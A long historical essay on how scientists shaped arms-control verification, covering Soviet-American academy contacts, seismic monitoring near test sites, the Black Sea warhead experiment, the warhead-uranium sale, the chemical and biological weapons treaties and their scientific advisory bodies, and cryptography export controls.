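The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. In June 1981 the committee began meeting with a matching group from the Soviet Academy, when official relations were very poor. In *International Security & Arms Control Committee Celebrates 25th Anniversary* (2005), Jeanloz and Harrington, who later led the committee, claim only that it kept communication open without replacing official talks.

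The academies' talks may have influenced Soviet policy on anti-satellite weapons. In August 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing them and proposed a treaty that drew heavily on a draft by Garwin and another American physicist. Von Hippel says the talks helped persuade the Soviet government. The government also had an obvious interest in stopping a newer American weapon.

After Reagan's speech on missile defence in March 1983, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy, founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. His deputy and later successor was Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute. Both had worked on nuclear fusion, an unusually open field, and both spoke good English and had travelled widely. Velikhov wanted Soviet scientists to warn Americans against missile defence, as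 American scientists had warned their Soviet counterparts in the 1960s.

The committee published an open letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds. Only the Federation of American Scientists replied directly. Its leaders, including von Hippel, went to Moscow in November 1983, although they had joined a partial boycott over the treatment of Andrei Sakharov, a dissident physicist whom the Soviet government had sent into internal exile. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, von Hippel (2021) recalls that the Americans hoped their hosts were influential but did not know whether they were.

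Velikhov and Sagdeev's committee advised the Soviet Union to answer Reagan's programme with cheap countermeasures rather than build a copy. It based its book on American magazines and rough calculations, yet some Soviet citizens wrote in to demand that the government prosecute the committee for giving away secrets. Von Hippel considers its direct effect on the American debate negligible but thinks it helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, to choose countermeasures. Gorbachev might have chosen them anyway, because earlier secret reviews had already pointed out the weaknesses of such defences and countermeasures were much cheaper.

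### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov suggested that scientists could use private money to monitor the test sites.

Three Western parties were interested. An international organisation of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States also stopped testing, and a seismologist at the US Geological Survey needed permission that the Reagan administration was unlikely to give. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, could start at once. Its physicist Thomas Cochran had already written to both leaders and learned that the Soviet foreign ministry would not accept his plan. A colleague then advised him to try the Soviet Academy. Amramina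 and Pilipenko date the resulting agreement to 28 May 1986. It provided for three stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk and three around the American site in Nevada.

Velikhov had obtained government approval over a weekend, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). But in Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel says that Gorbachev had not yet discussed the plan with the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. When Gorbachev did so in July, hardliners objected, and he told Velikhov that the project might have to stop. Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Von Hippel heard the story from Velikhov, whom it flatters, but it is consistent with the dates, since the Americans began work at the first station on 9 July.

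The NRDC raised the money for the American side, with early grants from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation. The Soviet Academy supplied seismologists and built the permanent stations. The American government had to approve the export of the seismometers and the use of federal land in Nevada. It was less helpful to the Soviet scientists. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 1986 that officials would not let them visit the equipment sites because they did not represent their government. According to Physics Today, the administration also made their visas conditional on watching a demonstration of the cable method, which it preferred to seismometers. The Soviet government refused this condition, and the seismologists did not start work in Nevada until 1988.

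At first the stations in Kazakhstan had no nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet moratorium was still in force. The scientists measured background noise and later set off chemical explosions of known size, including one of ten tons. The explosions showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves. This mattered because the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, and seismologists thought the administration had not allowed for the harder Soviet rock.

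The Americans also wanted to record higher frequencies than seismologists normally used for earthquakes. A recording made in Norway in September 1979 shows the advantage. A half-kiloton Soviet test happened while waves from a distant earthquake were arriving. Only the earthquake is visible between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles per second, but the test appears as a sharp peak between 3.2 and 5.2. To escape surface noise, the team planned to put its permanent seismometers in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where it expected them to detect explosions of only a few tons at the test site.

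In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop where the agreement took shape, worked on the measure with Representative Edward Markey. Von Hippel and his co-authors say that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the House. If so, the House was responding to the Soviet government's decision to let the Americans in, because the stations had been running for only a few weeks and had produced hardly any data. The Senate did not agree until 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law that October, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

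Better evidence of the project's importance comes from an opponent, Colonel Ed Nawrocki, who had worked for Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle. Nawrocki explained that Perle's office had made verification its main public objection to a test ban because it was a "showstopper". He said the NRDC was out to undermine that argument. The administration had other reasons for wanting to continue testing, and it would now have to defend them in public.

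The project could not keep the Soviet moratorium going. Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, and in June the NRDC and the Academy agreed to move the stations.

### The radar and the laser

In September 1987 Velikhov took another group of Americans, including three members of the House and two journalists, to the unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The visitors saw that the radar had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions, and the spacing of its receivers showed that its wavelength was too long for directing interceptors in battle. It was an early-warning radar in a forbidden place, which still violated the treaty but was less threatening than some in Washington had feared. The Soviet government began to tear the radar down two years later.

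In July 1989 Velikhov showed Americans a laser at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan. A Pentagon publication had described it as part of a secret Soviet counterpart to Reagan's programme. The Americans found only low-powered lasers, and the operators told them they had failed even to detect a reflection from a satellite fitted with a special mirror. The visit cleared up the suspicion about this site, but the hosts had chosen what to show, and the Americans could not rule out a stronger laser elsewhere.

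### The Black Sea experiment

American ships could fire nuclear cruise missiles at Moscow from the waters around Europe, and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty to limit these missiles. *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) describes the issue as one of the main problems delaying the treaty on strategic weapons. American negotiators argued that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without an intrusive inspection. The US Navy refused to let Soviet officials on board, and its policy was never to say whether a ship carried nuclear weapons.

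In December 1987 Gorbachev claimed that Soviet technology could detect nuclear weapons on ships from outside. At a joint workshop two months later, the Committee of Soviet Scientists presented a paper in which it found no technical basis for the claim. Its members were brave to contradict him, but they probably did not know what detection technology the Soviet Navy already had.

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy lent the cruiser *Slava* to the Academy and the NRDC for a day. The ship carried a single nuclear-armed cruise missile, in a launcher above the deck. A helicopter flew past with a neutron detector that physicists at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute had developed. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) gives the system's name as "Sovietnik". Warhead plutonium contains a little plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. The detector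 had a total area of 2.5 square metres and picked up these neutrons from as far as 70 metres, where it counted about one per second from the warhead. At twice that distance the count would fall to a quarter or less. Soviet physicists later told the Americans that the system had also flown over US nuclear-armed ships.

The experiment showed that an aircraft could detect a nuclear missile without anyone boarding the ship, at least if the missile stood in an exposed launcher. It did not show how to count warheads at sea. *Slava*'s launcher had no shielding, and everyone involved knew where the warhead was. American officials pointed out that a navy could shield its warheads, keep them below deck or store them ashore until they were needed. A positive reading therefore shows that a ship has at least one warhead, but a negative reading does not rule them out. Another Soviet team tried to find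 the warhead with a smaller gamma-ray detector on a passing ship and failed.

The American physicists measured gamma rays from the launcher through about eight centimetres of steel. In about 20 minutes they identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. They also worked out that the uranium was highly enriched and that some of it had been inside a reactor. They argued that such measurements would not reveal warhead designs, but an inspector who only needs to know whether a missile is nuclear does not need so much detail. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets.

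No treaty used the helicopter method. In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove nuclear cruise missiles from their countries' ships, and neither asked for verification. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) discusses the experiment and the question of how anyone could find a warhead in a satellite 1,200 miles up, more than 25,000 times the helicopter's detection range.

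### Neff's uranium proposal

The INF Treaty destroyed missiles but not their warheads, because American officials thought that checking the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists and the Soviet committee began a joint study of how to verify warhead destruction without revealing designs. The US Department of Energy later examined their method and did not dispute that it would work, but questioned its value when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had. That question led to research on nuclear archaeology, the estimation of past production from physical traces.

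Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on the uranium market, proposed that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. In October 1991 von Hippel invited him to a workshop in Washington that the NRDC had organised. Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, spent much of the workshop smoking in the corridor, and Neff made his case to him there.

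The arithmetic was attractive. Suppose that a kilogram of weapons uranium is 90% uranium-235, and that a power station needs fuel with 4.4%. If x is the number of kilograms of natural uranium, at 0.7%, to mix in, then

0.90 + 0.007x = 0.044(1 + x)

which gives x ≈ 23. One kilogram from a warhead becomes about 24 kilograms of fuel, too dilute for a bomb.

President Boris Yeltsin raised the idea with Bush in February 1992. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, from about 20,000 warheads. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations and earned Russia roughly $17 billion. The agreement nearly collapsed in the 1990s, when the United States privatised its uranium enrichment company, whose stocks depressed the market. Congress had to pay to take uranium off the market.

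Von Hippel calls it a rare case of a big step in arms control that one person outside government can take credit for. Neff seems to deserve that credit for the idea, but he was offering a buyer to a government that badly needed money and was losing control of its own country.

### How much the scientists changed

Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran took part in the events they describe, and they claim less in their text than in their title. They say that Gorbachev made the large cuts in nuclear weapons possible and that they helped, "along with many others". They also think that the American nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, created an opening. Von Hippel believes the movement persuaded Gorbachev that there was somebody in America to talk to.

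Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), makes the strongest scholarly case for the scientists' influence. He compared Soviet policy on tests and missile defence under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev, using the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Communist Party and the foreign ministry. He concludes that outsiders were at times crucial because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He also offers a theory of why they had more success in Moscow than in Washington. Few people can reach the leader of a centralised state, but a leader they convince can act quickly. In the United States almost anyone can lobby the government, so scientists have to compete with everyone else.

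The historians Kraft and Sachse are more cautious about Pugwash's influence. Pugwash participants preferred to talk in person or by telephone and avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, so the archives seldom show whether a conversation changed a decision. Kraft and Sachse suggest that researchers stop concentrating on influence in this narrow sense.

According to a rival account, Reagan's military spending pushed the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy and left Gorbachev no choice. In *The End of the Cold War*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) dismisses this as "conservative mythology". Abrams was hardly neutral, since he had helped found a physicians' group that the book praises. A milder version, in which the Soviet economy was failing by itself and Gorbachev wanted reform, is harder to dismiss. Evangelista also includes the cost of the arms race among the causes.

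The dates help somewhat to separate these explanations. Velikhov's committee existed for nearly two years before Gorbachev took office, with the same members and much the same ideas, but it opened no test sites or warships to foreigners in that time. So a receptive leader was probably necessary. The economy explains why that leader wanted to spend less on weapons, but not why he let American seismologists work near a test site. North Korea is far poorer and has kept its test site largely closed. The scientists gave Gorbachev specific steps to take, and they moved faster than his foreign ministry.

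Gorbachev also used the scientists. Velikhov twice asked von Hippel to present a conference's conclusions to Gorbachev, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, made the 1987 meeting its lead story. Von Hippel suspects that the intended audience was the Soviet hardliners, and that his title, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, made him sound to them like the head of all American science. If he is right, Gorbachev had already made up his mind and wanted support for his decision.

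| Case | Soviet or Russian side | American government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Gorbachev allowed them despite objections | Licensed equipment, restricted Soviet visitors | Stations opened; a test ban treaty only in 1996 |
| Krasnoyarsk visit, 1987 | Velikhov arranged access | Had already accused Moscow of a violation | Moscow admitted it in 1989 |
| Black Sea experiment, 1989 | Gorbachev backed it; the Navy lent a ship | Navy opposed inspections of its own ships | No treaty used the method |
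| Uranium sale, 1993–2013 | Mikhailov and Yeltsin wanted it | Bush and Clinton agreed | 500 tonnes diluted |
| Ban on nuclear reactors in orbit, 1988 | Sagdeev signed the proposal; the reactor builders fought it | Had its own reactor programme | No ban |

In the first four cases, a state owned whatever the scientists wanted to see or buy, so they needed only one government's permission to begin. Unofficial dialogues on AI usually need the consent of companies as well. The experiments and visits led to binding limits only when both governments wanted them. The proposal on orbiting reactors failed even though Gorbachev was in power and one of his best-known scientists had signed it. The Soviet reactor builders attacked the proposal through the state news agency, then sent a delegation to New Mexico to offer their reactors for sale.

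## Chemists, biologists and privately owned plants

Gorbachev could let foreigners onto a test site or a warship because the Soviet state owned both. Private companies own most of the plants that could make chemical or biological weapons, so a government that agrees to inspections needs the companies' cooperation. The negotiators of the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons got that cooperation. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001.

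### Meselson and the 1972 convention

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself, was the leading scientific critic of biological weapons. In 1963, as a government consultant, he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory, where an officer told him that these weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson took this as a reason not to develop them. He reasoned that the United States already had a huge nuclear arsenal, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons.

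Meselson promoted a petition that more than 5,000 scientists signed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Early in 1969 he declined a post in the Nixon administration, but he could still reach the White House because Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was a colleague from Harvard. The two ran into each other at an airport and discussed chemical and biological weapons. That September Meselson privately circulated a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of such weapons and which the United States had not yet ratified. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes the paper among its key documents.

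Like the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants, Meselson gave his advice while the government was still undecided. Thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near an Army nerve gas testing ground in Utah, Congress was asking questions, and in May 1969 the White House ordered a review. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended giving up biological weapons, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some. The case for giving them up prevailed on strategic grounds: nuclear weapons already deterred attack, biological weapons were slow and unpredictable in battle, and an American programme would encourage others to start their own.

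On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research to defence and backed a British proposal for a treaty. Meselson told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Nixon had little hesitation once the matter reached him. So many people were urging the same decision that nobody can say how much Meselson's papers mattered. His influence is easier to trace in the smaller decision about toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The announcement had left their status open, and the Army hoped to keep them as chemical weapons. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?*, and in February Nixon renounced toxins too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* gives Meselson all the credit for this, which is probably too much, because some officials also opposed the Army's position.

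Nixon's decision made it easier to agree on a treaty without verification. The United States had given up biological weapons without asking for anything in return, so even a doubtful Soviet promise was a gain. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) notes that many governments also saw little military use in these weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the gain from cheating looked so small that hardly any monitoring seemed necessary. Britain had deliberately separated biological from chemical weapons, which armies valued more and would not give up without verification. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

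The Soviet Union violated the convention on a very large scale. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed tainted meat. Meselson considered that explanation plausible for much of the 1980s. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that there had been a weapons programme, and Meselson took a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Meselson had been right about American interests, but he could not have predicted from the same reasoning how much Moscow would value biological weapons.

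### Preparing the chemical industry

Earlier arms control treaties had rarely affected private firms, apart from a few cases such as the INF inspections at missile factories, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). The negotiators in Geneva therefore tried out inspections before they agreed on the rules. Lewis's *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (1989) reported that by March 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had held mock inspections of their own chemical plants. The exercises taught officials what an inspector could learn from a working plant and got companies used to having inspectors on site. In June 1990 East Germany's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) described a harder exercise, which rehearsed an inspection prompted by an accusation.

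Governments also consulted the companies directly. In September 1989, officials and industry representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra. Bernauer writes in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that this conference and one other underscored that year's rapid progress. The main American trade association helped write the rules for protecting business secrets.

Chemical companies had their own reasons to help with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq had made poison gas with imported chemicals and equipment, and a West German firm had just been caught helping Libya build a weapons plant, so the industry's reputation was at risk. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American chemical firms lobbied for it, partly because they would have lost exports without it.

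### Lists, declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, so the ban also covers newly invented poisons. Because inspectors cannot see purpose, the negotiators drew up three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use outside weapons, which a country may make only in small amounts for research, medicine or protection. The other two schedules cover chemicals that industry uses. Companies declare their production to their own government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW sends inspectors to check a sample of the plants.

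| What the plant handles | Civilian use | Minimum notice | Longest routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 chemicals | Limited | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Large-scale | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals, above a set tonnage | Ordinary industry | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The last row includes plants whose products are harmless. *Chemical Weapons Inspection*, a guide from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that the risk comes from the equipment, which could also make toxic chemicals. The inspectors are most interested in multi-purpose plants, where the owner can switch products.

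The treaty caps the burden on each country. If P is the number of declared plant sites in the last two rows, the most inspections that these sites can receive in a year is

N = 3 + 0.05P, up to a maximum of 20

A country with 100 such sites receives at most 8 inspections, so the average site has about a one in twelve chance of being inspected. With 1,000 sites, the cap of 20 applies and the chance falls to one in fifty. The countries with the largest industries, which have the most places to hide a weapons programme, therefore have the smallest share of their sites inspected.

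Challenge inspections were meant to make up for this. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused government cannot refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The United States had already resisted such access during the missile talks.

The solution was managed access, a set of rules that let a site hide secrets unrelated to compliance while still showing that it complies. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, or let inspectors see only a few rooms, which they choose at random. If it refuses a request, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. Officials had tested these ideas too, and IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, used the results of the national trials to study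 the draft treaty's annex on confidential information.

In the treaty's first 25 years, no government asked for a challenge inspection, because asking means making a public accusation and risking an embarrassing failure. In practice, inspectors have relied on routine visits to check private industry.

### A day at a commercial plant

Suppose a company makes ingredients for dyes and medicines in a multi-purpose plant that produces no scheduled chemicals. The OPCW selects the site and notifies the government at least five days before the inspectors arrive, and the government calls the company. Officials meet the small inspection team at the airport, check its equipment and escort it to the plant. In its guide *Chemical Industry Inspections*, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells escorts to keep the inspection within its mandate, clear up misunderstandings and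 protect the company's confidential information.

The plant's managers first brief the inspectors for up to three hours on its layout, products and safety rules, and the inspectors present their plan. The inspectors then check whether the plant matches its declaration and whether there is any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. They walk from the raw materials store through the reactors to the warehouse and the waste treatment area, and consider whether the equipment suits the declared products. They may look at production records if the government agrees that this would help.

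An inspector may ask about a step at a reactor that the company considers its most valuable secret. The manager can withhold the temperature and the catalyst, and instead show how much material went in and how much product came out, so that the inspector can see that none has gone missing. If the team analyses a sample, it can set its software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty. The INF sensor limited what inspectors learned about missiles in a similar way.

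Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the government's representatives and list anything they could not resolve. They write a factual report within ten days, and the government can add its comments.

Such an inspection makes it riskier to use a declared plant for weapons and catches mistakes in declarations, but it can't find an undeclared plant. Routine visits to commercial plants did not uncover the best-known violations of the treaty, which are Syria's hidden stocks and the 2018 nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury.

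### VEREX and the biological protocol

In 1991 many members of the Biological Weapons Convention wanted to negotiate inspections for it too. Ward (2004) writes in *The BWC Protocol* that the United States refused, arguing that no international body could verify compliance. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the later talks. As a compromise, the members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint".

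VEREX held four sessions in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including satellite images, surveys of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring on site. The experts asked what information each measure would provide, whether it could tell forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and business secrets. They also analysed five combinations to see whether measures worked better together. They agreed in VEREX's *Report* (1993) that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some combinations might do better and that some of the measures would strengthen the convention.

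Ward calls these results vague and inconclusive, while supporters of a new agreement took them as encouragement. Both responses were possible because the mandate required the experts to agree unanimously and barred them from proposing a verification system, so they never had to say how much verification would be enough. The seismologists of 1958 had faced that question about nuclear tests.

VEREX also discussed two trial inspections. The Netherlands and Canada had inspected a large vaccine plant, and Britain had inspected a pilot plant for medicines. All three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. The evidence was encouraging, but it came from only two trials, both run by governments that were willing to be inspected.

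In 1994 the members agreed to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the mandate, which called for measures that were reliable, cheap and "as non-intrusive as possible". By 2000 the draft had three main elements. States would declare facilities that could serve either purpose, inspectors would visit some of these without any accusation, and inspectors could investigate a suspected violation if the new organisation's council voted for it.

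The American drug industry association, PhRMA, objected to non-challenge visits. A challenge would be rare, but any declared company might receive a visit, and the industry feared that this would expose its secrets and damage its reputation. A strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a biotechnology company's investment. Because bacteria reproduce, a competitor that obtained a few cells could grow more, which is rarely possible with a chemical sample. The Federation of American Scientists considered the visits essential. Pearson (1997) had made the same case in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*.

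The two organisations still wrote a joint paper (Klotz and colleagues). They supported declarations and challenge investigations, although they disagreed on details. They also wanted managed access at every inspection, with the site's manager deciding what to show. Under the chemical treaty, challenge inspections have gone unused and verification has relied on routine visits, so a protocol without routine visits would probably have had little effect on private plants.

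In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text. An American government review reportedly found 38 problems with it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could save it. In his view it would not help the United States verify compliance, and it would endanger defence and business secrets. The other governments decided not to finish the protocol without the United States, as Rissanen (2001) reported in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*.

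### Verifiability or industry?

One reading is that the protocol failed because biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones. Ward argues that a few kilograms of a biological agent could do enormous harm, that the equipment might fit in a single room, and that a state could take over a legitimate factory when it decided to attack, without keeping a stockpile. A useful chemical arsenal runs to many tonnes, so its production and storage leave more for inspectors to find. On this view, copying the chemical treaty would have sent inspectors to honest companies while a secret programme continued elsewhere.

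The other explanation is that the drug companies defeated the biological weapons protocol. Mahley cited business secrets among his reasons for rejecting it, and the industry objected mainly to visits, which the American government had already weakened. According to Ward, Washington came to accept random visits that would make a site more transparent but would not confirm its declaration. The trial inspections suggest that the risk to secrets was manageable. The chemical industry had also worried about confidentiality at first, but it came to support the Chemical Weapons Convention.

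A reporter put the second reading to Mahley on the day of the rejection. In *Transcript: Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he called it incorrect and said that every agency had weighed the text's security value against its drawbacks. He would have been expected to say this even if the reading were correct. But the industry had publicly accepted declarations and challenge investigations, so its position did not require the government to reject the whole protocol.

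Neither explanation accounts for the timing. Biology was as hard to verify in 2000 as in 2001, and the companies wanted the same things in both years. According to Ward, the Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could verify the convention, but it thought more openness might still deter cheating. The protocol's supporters had the same aim, which the CBW Bulletin (2001) described as making any government that considered a violation less certain it could hide it. The new Bush administration judged the protocol by whether it would verify compliance, and the protocol failed that test.

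Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. Russia, which he suspected of still running an illegal programme, wanted the text to specify permitted quantities of agents. Iran, China and others wanted to loosen export controls. Every decision required consensus, and by May 2001 several of these governments had rejected the chairman's text as a basis for agreement. Ward was defending his own side, but the objections are on record. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, call the American decision a huge mistake and count more than 50 states that supported the text. Ward mentions that some of the same objectors had won late concessions in the chemical talks and then accepted a treaty, so the protocol might have ended the same way.

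The difficulty of verifying a ban on biological weapons probably mattered more than the industry's lobbying, mainly because it weakened the case that governments could make to the companies. Chemical firms accepted inspectors in return for a treaty that offered a fair chance of detecting large-scale weapons production and protected their exports. Biotechnology firms faced a greater risk to their secrets and would have received less security and no trade advantage. A government that expected inspections to find weapons could have insisted on them, but the American government did not expect them to.

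Researchers on the VERIBIO project in Hamburg are testing whether an AI model can recognise when the bacteria in an industrial process are not the declared strain, without revealing the details of the process. The United Nations' disarmament research institute describes the research as early-stage (UNIDIR, 2026).

### The chemical treaty's advisory board

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gave its members a permanent source of scientific advice. The OPCW's director-general appoints the 25 rotating members of its Scientific Advisory Board from candidates put forward by governments, but they serve as individuals. The board follows new science and technology and reports to the director-general, who can ask it to set up a temporary working group with outside experts when a subject needs closer study, as Hotchkiss and Clapham explain.

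One such group, on education and outreach, led the OPCW to create a separate advisory board on that subject. In 2024 the Scientific Advisory Board recommended a working group on AI, and the director-general set one up from 1 January 2025, according to OPCW (2025). He could do both without asking governments to change any obligation. Advice that affects what companies must declare takes longer to put into effect. The Scientific Advisory Board worked in its early years on how dilute some scheduled chemicals must be before a plant can stop declaring them, but the member states settled on guidelines only in 2009.

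The AI group's 124-page report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026. In a presentation the next month, OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group described AI as a significant opportunity with risks that the organisation can manage. It said that human control "must remain central" and that AI should add to expertise, not replace it. The group also said that it had kept to science and left politics to the director-general and the member states. That is the honest broker's position, although the statement about human control is already policy advice.

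### The proposed biological board

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body. Its members review scientific developments at their own meetings, where diplomats speak for governments. In 2022 they decided to develop a scientific advisory mechanism and another to help poorer members with peaceful uses of biology, and asked a working group to design both.

In February 2024, experts from all five United Nations regional groups met in Trieste to simulate an advisory session on AI and biosecurity, which the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) urged governments to let the experts who advise them raise subjects themselves instead of only answering questions.

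The design now under negotiation combines a Review Group open to every member state with a smaller Reporting Committee that would do the detailed work. At the August 2026 session, negotiators agreed that the Review Group would report every year and that temporary working groups could study particular subjects (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). They had long agreed that the experts would serve as individuals, but they had not settled how to balance the experts' regions and sexes or what to do about an expert who hides a conflict of interest.

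They also disagree about where the new bodies should need consensus. If the Review Group had to approve scientific findings unanimously, a single government could block any finding it disliked. The OPCW's board doesn't have this difficulty, because governments have no seats on it.

By the end of August the negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the working group's draft report. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the whole text is accepted, so a final agreement is less close than that figure suggests. The advisory body therefore depends on unrelated disputes over sanctions, export controls and verification. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States was the only state that would not accept the wording about regions and sexes.

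The working group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If the group agrees, the convention's 2027 review conference could set up the advisory body. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, is optimistic, but he warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

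## Advice on dual-use research and software

A chemical inspector can compare the materials that entered a plant with the products that left it. This doesn't work for knowledge or software, because copying them leaves the original in place. Scientists who advised on encryption and dangerous pathogens therefore had no stockpiles to count, and governments instead asked them what researchers should publish, what public money should fund and what companies could sell abroad.

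### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. For most of history, its main users were governments. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) worked both to keep the country's own messages secret and to read those of other countries. The government put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, so exporters needed the State Department's approval. The department had no deadline for deciding, and no court could review a refusal. For ordinary dual-use goods, the Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign firms already sold an equivalent.

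According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), export controls on cryptography served to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government examine and influence commercial products, since a company had to explain its product to get a licence.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA was losing its near-monopoly on expertise in cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that the cryptography papers it published might break export law. After several years of argument, researchers and the agency settled on a voluntary system in which the NSA could read cryptography papers before publication and ask for changes.

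### The Corson report

The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from open American science. In March 1982 the National Academy of Sciences and the Defense Department agreed on a study, which the department partly funded. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel of 19. The members included James Killian and Wolfgang Panofsky, both veterans of the test-ban debates, and a former director of the NSA. Intelligence officials gave the panel three secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearance attended two more.

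The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology but very little of it through universities or open publication. The panel advised against any restriction on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with a short path from basic science to use.
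- It had direct military applications, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other friendly source had equally secure controls.

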